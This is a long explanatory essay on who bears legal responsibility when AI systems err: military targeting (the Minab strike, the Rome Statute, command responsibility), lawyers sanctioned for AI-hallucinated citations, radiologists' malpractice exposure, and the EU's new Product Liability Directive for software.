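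Woodcock and Dorsey think American commanders should have known of the danger at Minab. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that updates were far slower. The analyst also said that the agency had fully developed few of Iran's hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and that its leaders found this level of upkeep acceptable. These are one person's allegations, and commanders elsewhere may not have known what the agency's leaders knew. But if the problem was as familiar as the analyst says, asking when the record was last validated would have been an obvious precaution.

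Woodcock and Dorsey also fear that AI will change what counts as reasonable. If attacking a thousand targets in a day becomes normal, a court may ask only what checking was feasible at that pace. The wording of Article 57 supports a stricter view, because the duty also binds the people who plan an attack, and they choose the pace. A gun crew under fire may have seconds to check a target, but planners with weeks to prepare the first day of a war can take targets off the list until somebody has looked at them.

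### The responsibility of the state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Article 3 of the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, contains almost the same rule. Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute provides that the statute's rules on individual criminal responsibility do not affect the responsibility of states under international law.

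A claimant against a state does not have to identify one guilty person. At Minab, one office failed to correct the record, another used it, and leaders set a pace that left little time for checks. Each failure might be too small or too innocent for a criminal charge, but the state is responsible for all of them. The use of AI does not change this, because the state's own forces chose the software and fired the missiles.

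Under these rules, a state owes compensation for civilian deaths only if there has been a violation. Woodcock and Dorsey treat harm from a genuine accident as lawful. If an attacker takes every feasible precaution and still hits a school, the victims may have no legal claim, although a government can choose to pay them.

Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. National courts usually refuse to hear claims against a foreign state over its conduct in war. A state responsible for an attack may therefore avoid paying compensation for decades. The United States rejects even the UN mission's finding that it broke the law at Minab.

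### Intent, recklessness and honest mistake

Criminal liability depends on what a person knew and meant to do. Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, which includes being aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it means the person lacked the required state of mind.

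The table applies these rules to an invented officer who approves an AI system's recommendation to strike a building. The building is a school.

| State of mind | What the officer did | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Saw pupils in a recent image and approved the strike anyway | Yes |
| Recklessness | Dismissed an alert that the record was years out of date, aware that the building might be civilian | Doubtful |
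| Negligence | Never asked how old the record was | No |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Checked recent images and reports, all of which wrongly showed a barracks | No |

Scharf and Bazzy think the main question is whether relying on the faulty intelligence was a *reasonable* mistake. Many national laws require this, but Article 32 does not, so an officer who sincerely but unreasonably trusted the AI could still have a defence at the ICC. A court would consider how unreasonable the mistake was mainly to judge whether the officer was telling the truth. Automation bias could therefore help a defendant, because the more an officer trusted the AI, the harder it is to prove that the officer knew the target was civilian.

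Recklessness is the most disputed standard in the table. The ICC's standard uses the phrase "will occur", which is much stronger than "may occur", and Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes in the conduct of attacks require direct intent. (AWS are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention.) But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The UN mission's finding of recklessness at Minab would fit that standard better than the ICC's. The mission's finding was about a state, so a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular officer knew.

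A known error rate makes it harder to judge what a commander knew. The lists from Israel's Lavender system reportedly had an error rate of up to 10 percent. At that rate, if a commander approved 1,000 names with no further checks, about 100 would be wrong. The commander would be practically certain of hitting some people who were not militants, yet could say of each name that it was probably correct. A court might find that the commander only took a risk if it considered each attack separately, but that the commander acted with knowledge if it treated approval of the whole list as a single act.

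The relevant error rate would be the one that remained after any human checks. *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, presents the Israeli military's account that AI is used only to gather intelligence at an early stage, and that people later corroborate the target and review its legality. If those checks were thorough, the final error rate was much lower than Lavender's. Reports that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a name suggest the checks were not thorough, but those reports are disputed.

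An officer also cannot claim to have been following the AI's orders, because a system's recommendation is not an order. Article 33 gives a narrow defence to people who obey a superior's order if they had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not obviously unlawful. But if a colonel orders an analyst to approve whatever the system recommends, the analyst might have this defence, and the colonel would have to explain the order.

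### Command responsibility when the subordinate is software

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them, or refer them for investigation. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the intent that Article 30 usually requires, so command responsibility looks attractive to lawyers who want to hold someone responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

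But Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and an AI system cannot commit one. The ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and software has no intent for a prosecutor to prove. The commander's duty to punish subordinates also makes no sense when applied to software. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge an objection from the legal scholar Guido Acquaviva, who wrote in 2023 that Article 28 is built around human beings and may leave a gap where autonomous weapons cause the harm.

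The accountability gap can extend up the chain of command. If an AI system mislabels a school as a military target and the analyst, the planner and the approving officer all sincerely believe the label, none of them has committed a war crime under the Rome Statute. Their general then cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime, because there was none, even if the general should have known that the database was unreliable.

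Command responsibility still applies to commanders whose subordinates misuse the software. Suppose an analyst knows that three of the buildings on an AI-generated list are clinics and forwards them anyway to meet a quota. If the records show repeated complaints about this analyst, the commander should have known and had to act. After the attack, the commander would also have to refer the case for investigation. An officer who personally approved an unlawful strike is directly responsible for that decision under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, rather than under Article 28, which covers command responsibility.

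The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister whose only failing was not asking enough questions is not liable under this rule, unless he or she was effectively acting as a military commander.

### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

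Scharf and Bazzy want judges to extend existing doctrines to cover AI. They first propose treating a decision support system as a "digital subordinate" that a commander would have to train, monitor and be able to override. Training here means designing and testing the system to comply with the law and correcting its errors. If the system caused unlawful harm, only people could face punishment, and they would be judged by what they should have known. Scharf and Bazzy would apply this not only to military officers but also to operators, procurement officials and developers, whom they describe as de facto commanders of different parts of the system.

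Treating software as a subordinate would give commanders a strong reason to ask what a system cannot do, but it does not fit the text of the Rome Statute because it relies on analogy. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, requires them to construe it strictly, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A developer who finished work on a program two years before an attack also had no effective control over the forces that used it.

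The second proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. It relies on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Prosecutors first charged Katanga as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the attack, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue by analogy that someone who fields an AI system despite a known and substantial risk of unlawful strikes has contributed to the crimes that follow. They also see a practical benefit in preventing people from protecting themselves by remaining ignorant of how the system works.

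However, the members of the militia that Katanga armed meant to kill civilians. The judges applied Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to crimes committed by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. An AI system is not a person and has no intentions, and headquarters staff who believe they are bombing a barracks have no criminal purpose. The proposal would work where officers deliberately used AI to attack civilians, but prosecutors could already charge those officers as principals.

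Scharf and Bazzy prefer their proposals to strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove any fault. Other scholars have proposed strict liability for AI, partly because intent is so hard to prove. Scharf and Bazzy object that it would punish people for serious crimes without showing that they were to blame, and that states would have to negotiate new treaties when many resist new limits. Reopening the old treaties might even weaken them. The same political difficulty explains why they turn to judges, but Article 22 restrains judges most. A national parliament has more freedom, and could make it an offence for an officer to field a targeting system without testing it.

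### How the elements of a crime may change

Bo examines how AI affects each element of a war crime, rather than giving the machine a new legal role. The first element is the act, and it can be hard to say who launched an attack when software nominates the target, several people review it and another person fires. Bo expects prosecutors to pay more attention to omissions, such as failing to supervise the system, because people's role is increasingly to supervise.

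The second element is state of mind. Bo expects a shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, so a court would ask whether the user could foresee and understand the danger of unintended harm. The third element is causation. Years may pass between a programmer's choice and a death, and many people may act in between, so courts would again have to ask what the programmer could have foreseen. If the system is opaque, even experts may be unable to show which choice led to the strike.

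Bo calls this a predictive exercise, and as of 2025 no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system. The predicted shift towards risk also faces the same obstacle as Scharf and Bazzy's proposals, because ICC judges cannot lower the intent requirement on their own. Legislators could, but they would have to define which risks are criminal. Every commander knows that some attacks go wrong, so a law that punished mere awareness of that fact would make almost any use of force a crime.

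Bo's article replies to Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who argues that AI creates no new accountability problem. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks an accountability gap caused by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Heller is right about the present law, but Bo questions whether such gaps are inevitable. Many so-called mistakes come from failures that an organisation could have corrected. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how nobody ends up accepting blame. The person who estimates civilian deaths feels pressure from the commander, and the commander relies on the estimate, so each can believe that someone else was at fault.

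### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument for such gaps in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. It would be unfair to blame either of them for harm they could not foresee or prevent.

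The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths. If such a weapon killed soldiers who were surrendering, the programmers might have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, the commander would not have controlled the choice, and nobody could meaningfully punish the weapon.

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026) that decision support systems may not avoid this problem even though a person approves every attack, because the approval may be only a "nominal input". Villar does not object to software that displays information for people to assess, but does object to systems that select features, match people to a profile and present them as targets ready for approval. For example, a farmer who carries ammunition for a militia can lose protection from attack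 while doing so, but regains it after stopping. An officer who sees only a profile built from a week of phone records may not be able to tell whether the farmer is protected now. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reach a similar view from reports about Israeli systems, which they think could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

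Villar goes too far in concluding that approving such profiles makes proper care unfeasible. An officer can ask for the underlying reports, order a new image or wait for a patrol, if the procedure allows it. The experiments on human checking also found large differences between people, tasks and screen designs. Whether approval is nominal therefore depends on the officer's time, evidence and authority, which somebody else usually decides.

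The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the people who chose to field the system, approved it after testing, and told the staff to rely on it can be responsible for running the risk without having predicted a particular error. If tests show that a system mislabels one building in fifty, the official who allows its use without a second check has accepted that rate. The reply is especially strong for Minab, where the reported cause was an old record that people had failed to correct, not something unpredictable that a machine had learned.

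But responsibility for taking a risk is not the same as guilt for a war crime, so this reply leaves much of the gap in criminal responsibility open. It also requires investigators to trace the choices. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles: the "black box", where nobody can fully explain a system's outputs, and the "problem of many hands", where many people's decisions over the system's life affect the result. Good records help more with the second problem than the first.

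The state is legally responsible whether or not any individual is to blame, which gives victims a party with money to sue if they can find a court to hear the case. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who was looking for a person who could justly be blamed. Compensation from the treasury also gives the next commander little reason to be careful unless the government disciplines those who caused the loss.

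### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The person loses their reputation or career, which protects the system and its makers.

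Bo draws on Elish's research into aviation accidents, which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot as automated systems took over more control of the flight, and that people blamed the nearest human operators when supposedly foolproof technology failed. Bo finds the same tendency in some self-driving car cases. Soldiers and drivers work under very different rules, but an officer who approved a strike is also the easiest person to identify afterwards.

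The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik calls some of these failures "forced errors", which Bo describes as human mistakes that the rest of the system made inevitable. Suppose an officer has one minute per target, sees no image and receives no warning that the record is old. The officer makes the final mistake, but almost anyone in that position would make it. Punishing the officer would not help the next one, who would work under the same conditions. Scharf and Bazzy likewise argue that holding only the analysts accountable would leave faulty military procedures in place.

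The idea can also excuse too much. At Minab, an officer who dismissed an alert about old intelligence had more control than one who never received it. An investigator can separate such cases by asking what the person knew, what they could have refused, and what would have happened if they had refused. If refusing would have ended the officer's career, whoever made that the penalty shares the blame.

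### Where states stand in the UN talks

A group of government experts meets in Geneva to discuss military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Since 2023, states have also discussed it in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly and, outside the UN, at a series of summits on responsible military AI.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, states agree on some basic principles. International law applies to both autonomous weapons and decision support systems, and people remain responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The Pentagon's position that people, not software, are responsible is therefore close to the common view.

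Villar reported in April 2026 that years of talks in Geneva had not produced agreement among states on how much a person has to do. Some states accept "sufficient" or "appropriate" human involvement, while others want "meaningful" human control. An officer who approves a target in a few seconds might satisfy a loose reading of "sufficient" or "appropriate" but would hardly satisfy "meaningful".

Decision support systems also fall largely outside the Geneva talks. The group's latest description of an autonomous weapon covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Systems such as Maven do not fit the description because a person approves the target. Villar thinks armed forces use decision support partly to make controversial AI targeting look legitimate. Villar's article gives no direct evidence of that motive, but under the description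 a hurried approval excludes a system just as a careful one does.

No international forum was dedicated to AI decision support when Blanchard and Bruun published their comparison in June 2025. They described three options for states. States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of work but leave little room for uses such as logistics. They could start a separate process, which would take longer and might produce conflicting rules. Or they could cover it only in broad statements on military AI, which would probably lack detailed safeguards.

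States could also use the existing duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. It is unclear whether decision support software counts as one of these. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that it does when it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. If states accepted this view, their lawyers would have to examine a targeting system before its first use and could ask whether it detects out-of-date records.

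## Judging professionals and suppliers in civilian law

Victims of an unlawful attack seldom find a court that will hear them, but civilian courts regularly decide who pays when someone relied on another person's knowledge and that person was wrong. They did so long before AI, and their rules for ships' masters are nearly the opposite of their rules for company directors.

### A ship's master and a pilot

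A pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour or channel. The pilot normally gives the orders for course and speed, because the master (the captain) may not know the local waters. International watchkeeping standards still leave the master responsible for the ship's safety. The master must tell the pilot how the ship handles, agree on the route, keep watching, and take over if the pilot puts the ship in danger.

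The shipowner usually pays for an accident, even where the law requires the ship to take a pilot. Under Britain's Pilotage Act 1987, compulsory pilotage does not reduce the liability of the owner or master for damage the ship causes, while the pilot's liability is capped at £1,000 plus the fee for the voyage. The Panama Canal is an exception. Its pilots take control of a ship's movements, and the canal authority accepts liability for some accidents.

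In November 2007 the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland in thick fog with a pilot aboard, struck the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and spilled more than 53,000 gallons of fuel oil. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that prescription drugs had impaired the pilot's thinking, that he and the master had not properly discussed the route, and that the master had not supervised him effectively. The pilot went to prison for ten months, and the company that managed the ship paid a $10 million penalty.

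A ship's pilot, like a supporting commander, contributes knowledge that the leader lacks. But the ship's master can countermand any order the pilot gives, whereas the commander of a supply column cannot tell the supporting fighters how to fly. The master's greater accountability matches this wider authority. A commander asked to approve an AI-drafted route can refuse it, just as the master can overrule the pilot, but cannot see the route as the master can see the water.

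### Company directors

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, is more lenient toward directors. Section 141(e) of the state's company law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Without such a rule, a director who attends eight meetings a year would have to redo the accountants' work or risk paying for their mistakes.

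The protection for directors who rely on advice from others has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, saw no written valuation and did not ask where the price came from. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways for shareholders to defeat the protection, such as showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

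The law protects directors who rely on reports from a "person", so a director who consults a chatbot directly is probably not protected. If the finance chief uses AI to prepare a forecast and presents it to the board, the directors can rely on the finance chief, who then has to answer for the forecast. The relief headquarters solved the problem the same way, by having a named person vouch for each set of figures.

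| Leader | Control over the helper | Position if the help is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Supported commander | Sets priorities and can reject a concept, but does not choose tactics | Accountable for the mission, but not for the supporting commander's own failures |
| Ship's master | Can countermand any order | Still responsible for the ship's safety, and the owner usually pays |
| Company director | Can question or reject the advice | Owes no damages if the reliance was careful and honest, but still answers to shareholders |

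### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who use AI face a rule much closer to the master's. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases or quotations from real ones, and lawyers have put these "hallucinations" before judges. Sharp (2025) set out the English rule in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. Lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. In one of the two cases before the court, a solicitor had relied on the client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited in the documents did not exist.

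The penalties depend on what the lawyer knew, much as criminal liability does in war.

| English court's response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough by itself |
| Order to pay wasted costs | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently and caused unnecessary expense |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
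| Contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with justice |

Sharp also placed a duty on heads of chambers and managing partners, who must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues understand the rules. In future cases, judges will ask whether they did. Their responsibility resembles that of the people who set the pace of work in a headquarters, because a partner who allows an hour for research that needs a day makes proper checking unlikely.

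American courts have reached a similar position without special rules for AI. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, explains that a federal appeals court considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy. In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted to using AI only when the judges asked directly. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been candid.

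In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a client received a much heavier penalty. According to Judge Failla, 14 of the 60 cases in its lawyer's brief did not exist. After her warnings, the lawyer filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so the client, a company accused of trademark infringement, lost without a decision on its arguments. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing lawyer who had reported the errors, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The client can presumably now only sue its lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out. It would then probably have to prove that it could have won with a competent lawyer.

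### Why blaming the tool fails

Under the American federal rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and software cannot certify this in the lawyer's place. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor for fabricated quotations in an AI-drafted brief. It would ordinarily have imposed a harsher sanction, but the prosecutor had already suffered professionally. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports that he had resigned after thirty years.

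The defence is also weak because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and read the case. A commander, by contrast, may have no way to test a bridge before trucks cross it. Lawyers are therefore rarely in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for something beyond their control.

Checking AI output with more AI does not help either. The lawyer in the Flycatcher case put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In Louisiana, a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

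Using specialist software does not excuse a professional's errors, although such software may be more reliable. A database of AI hallucination cases kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes fines for lawyers who used LexisNexis and CoCounsel, both professional legal products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, whose tests found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools. Newer products are probably better, but even small error rates add up over a long brief or a supply plan.

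Lawyers have also tried blaming each other. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner generated text with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not think that the final review included checking cases. Opposing lawyers eventually found fourteen citations that did not support the claims they were cited for. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafting partner $10,000. The equivalent at the relief headquarters would be two people sharing a duty to check, each assuming that the other had done it.

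### How often courts catch it

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions may raise the total. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin credits the later decline mainly to better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

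The database mostly counts decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It includes people who represented themselves, many of whom received only a warning, but cannot include errors that nobody noticed. Elrod observed that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than cases that do not exist. Some of the decline could therefore be because more errors go unnoticed.

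### Doctors who follow or override AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury. When an AI advises the doctor, its advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow it or not.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Negligent if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Usually no injury from the advice |
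| Doctor overrode it | Usually no injury from the decision | Negligent if a competent doctor would have heeded the warning |

In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that these rules encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe in court even if unusual advice from an AI system would have been better. That protection weakens if the patient's file contains the AI's correct warning and jurors hold it against the doctor.

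Two experiments tested how jurors might react. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. Researchers randomly divided them into five groups. One group read nothing about AI, while the others read that AI had either caught or missed the abnormality. Some also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the groups without AI and with an AI that missed the bleed.

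The second experiment, from March 2026, had 282 mock jurors and varied how the radiologist used the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the radiologist in the scenario missed a bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and again after the warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the percentages.

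| Brain-bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | Over 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI caught the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026: no AI | 56.3% |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

Jurors clearly judged the radiologist more harshly for overriding a correct warning. Agreeing with a wrong AI helped the radiologist very little, and the difference between 56 and 50 percent could be chance in groups of this size. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe toward a radiologist who had overridden the AI when they were told its error rates. This is reasonable, because if only one warning in ten turns out to be a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a warning is usually right.

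The second experiment is more troubling because the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. Jurors apparently took the first, independent reading as a sign of care. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer but should reduce legal liability, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability. A hospital could therefore gain legal protection from a second reading that catches no more bleeds. The mock jurors read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together before they decide.

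### Whether ignoring better AI could become negligent

In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a report on its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through the same cases by asking questions and choosing tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2 percent of the time and the doctors 36.1 percent, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent.

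These figures limit how often a doctor could be right when the system is wrong. In 100 of the difficult cases, the system would be wrong in about 17, so the doctor alone could be right in at most 17. If the doctor reached that maximum, both would be right in 19 cases and the system alone in 64. So when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system at least 79 percent of the time (64 of 81 cases). A doctor who overrode the system without a specific reason would usually be making a mistake.

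UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the doctors in the test worked alone, whereas hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. GPT-5, an ordinary language model, also reached 78.9 percent on the difficult cases with a short prompt, so a doctor might get most of the benefit without Microsoft's product. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that another program answered the system's questions from written records and sometimes made up an answer when the record had none. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. Nobody measured whether patients recovered better. Microsoft plans to test the system with consenting patients at a Boston hospital and expects major deployments in 2027.

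Courts sometimes find that a whole profession or industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can lag in adopting a useful device. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless and reliable glaucoma test, although doctors did not routinely test people under 40.

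MAI-DxO has not yet met that standard, since nobody has shown that it helps real patients. If the Boston test and others like it succeed and hospitals can buy the system cheaply, a patient's lawyer could make the same argument as in *Helling*. The lawyer would probably have a stronger case against the hospital than against the doctor, who cannot consult a system that the hospital has not bought. The mock jurors' reactions suggest that a doctor is at more risk of being held liable if the system is already on the screen and the doctor ignores it without giving a reason. Doctors would still not have to follow the system, because a competent doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the record.

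### Institutions that answered for AI errors

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the report was published in 2025, an academic, Christopher Rudge, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

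The Deloitte case is unusually clear because there was a contract, the report was published, and an outside reader knew the subject. Deloitte answered to the department that had paid for the work. Welfare recipients had no contract with Deloitte, so they would have needed another ground for a claim if a false source had led to a harmful recommendation.

Courts make such mistakes too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case about limits on teaching diversity in public schools. A federal judge's order blocking the limits cited a non-existent decision, misidentified parties, and included invented extracts of legislation and statements from people who did not exist. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order in the case and reassigned it to another judge.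 The judge was thus held responsible for the clerk's work, but the people who had won that order also lost its protection.

### Suing the supplier of a defective AI system

The AI supplier did not have to pay in any of these cases. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive could change that for physical injuries. It replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and stays liable for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply necessary security updates.

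Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, or the loss of data that is not used for work. A company that lost a lawsuit because of invented citations cannot claim, and neither can a bank customer who was wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

There is also a dispute over whether bad advice can be a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed it hurt her foot, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product, so a supplier might argue that an AI-drafted treatment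 plan is only information. The patient could answer that the defect is in the program, which the supplier sold to give safe advice about particular patients. The patient's argument seems stronger for diagnostic software than for a general chatbot, but judges have not yet decided the question.

Suppose hospital software misses a brain bleed, and the patient is left disabled. The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that they were injured, and that the defect caused the injury. One missed bleed does not prove a defect, because even a good system misses some. The patient first needs enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as an independent doctor's opinion that the bleed was easy to see. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, including test results, while protecting trade secrets.

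Suppose the supplier advertised that its software misses 5 percent of bleeds, but the disclosed records show that it missed 10 of 50 bleeds on the type of scanner this hospital uses. If the advertised rate held for this scanner, the chance of ten or more misses in 50 would be about 1 in 6,000. The records would therefore be strong evidence that the software was less safe on this scanner than people were entitled to expect.

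The directive also lets courts presume a defect if the supplier withholds evidence, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that the hospital had altered the scans. It can't reduce what it owes the patient merely because the radiologist also made a mistake.

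### National law and the abandoned liability directive

A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If a country misses the December deadline, a patient there cannot use the new rules against a private supplier until the national law takes effect. The new rules also cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software that a hospital installed in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

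National laws may also differ on one defence. A supplier can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the directive lets countries remove this defence within limits. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, whose makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Being unable to explain a fault is not enough to establish the defence, however, because testing might still have revealed the fault.

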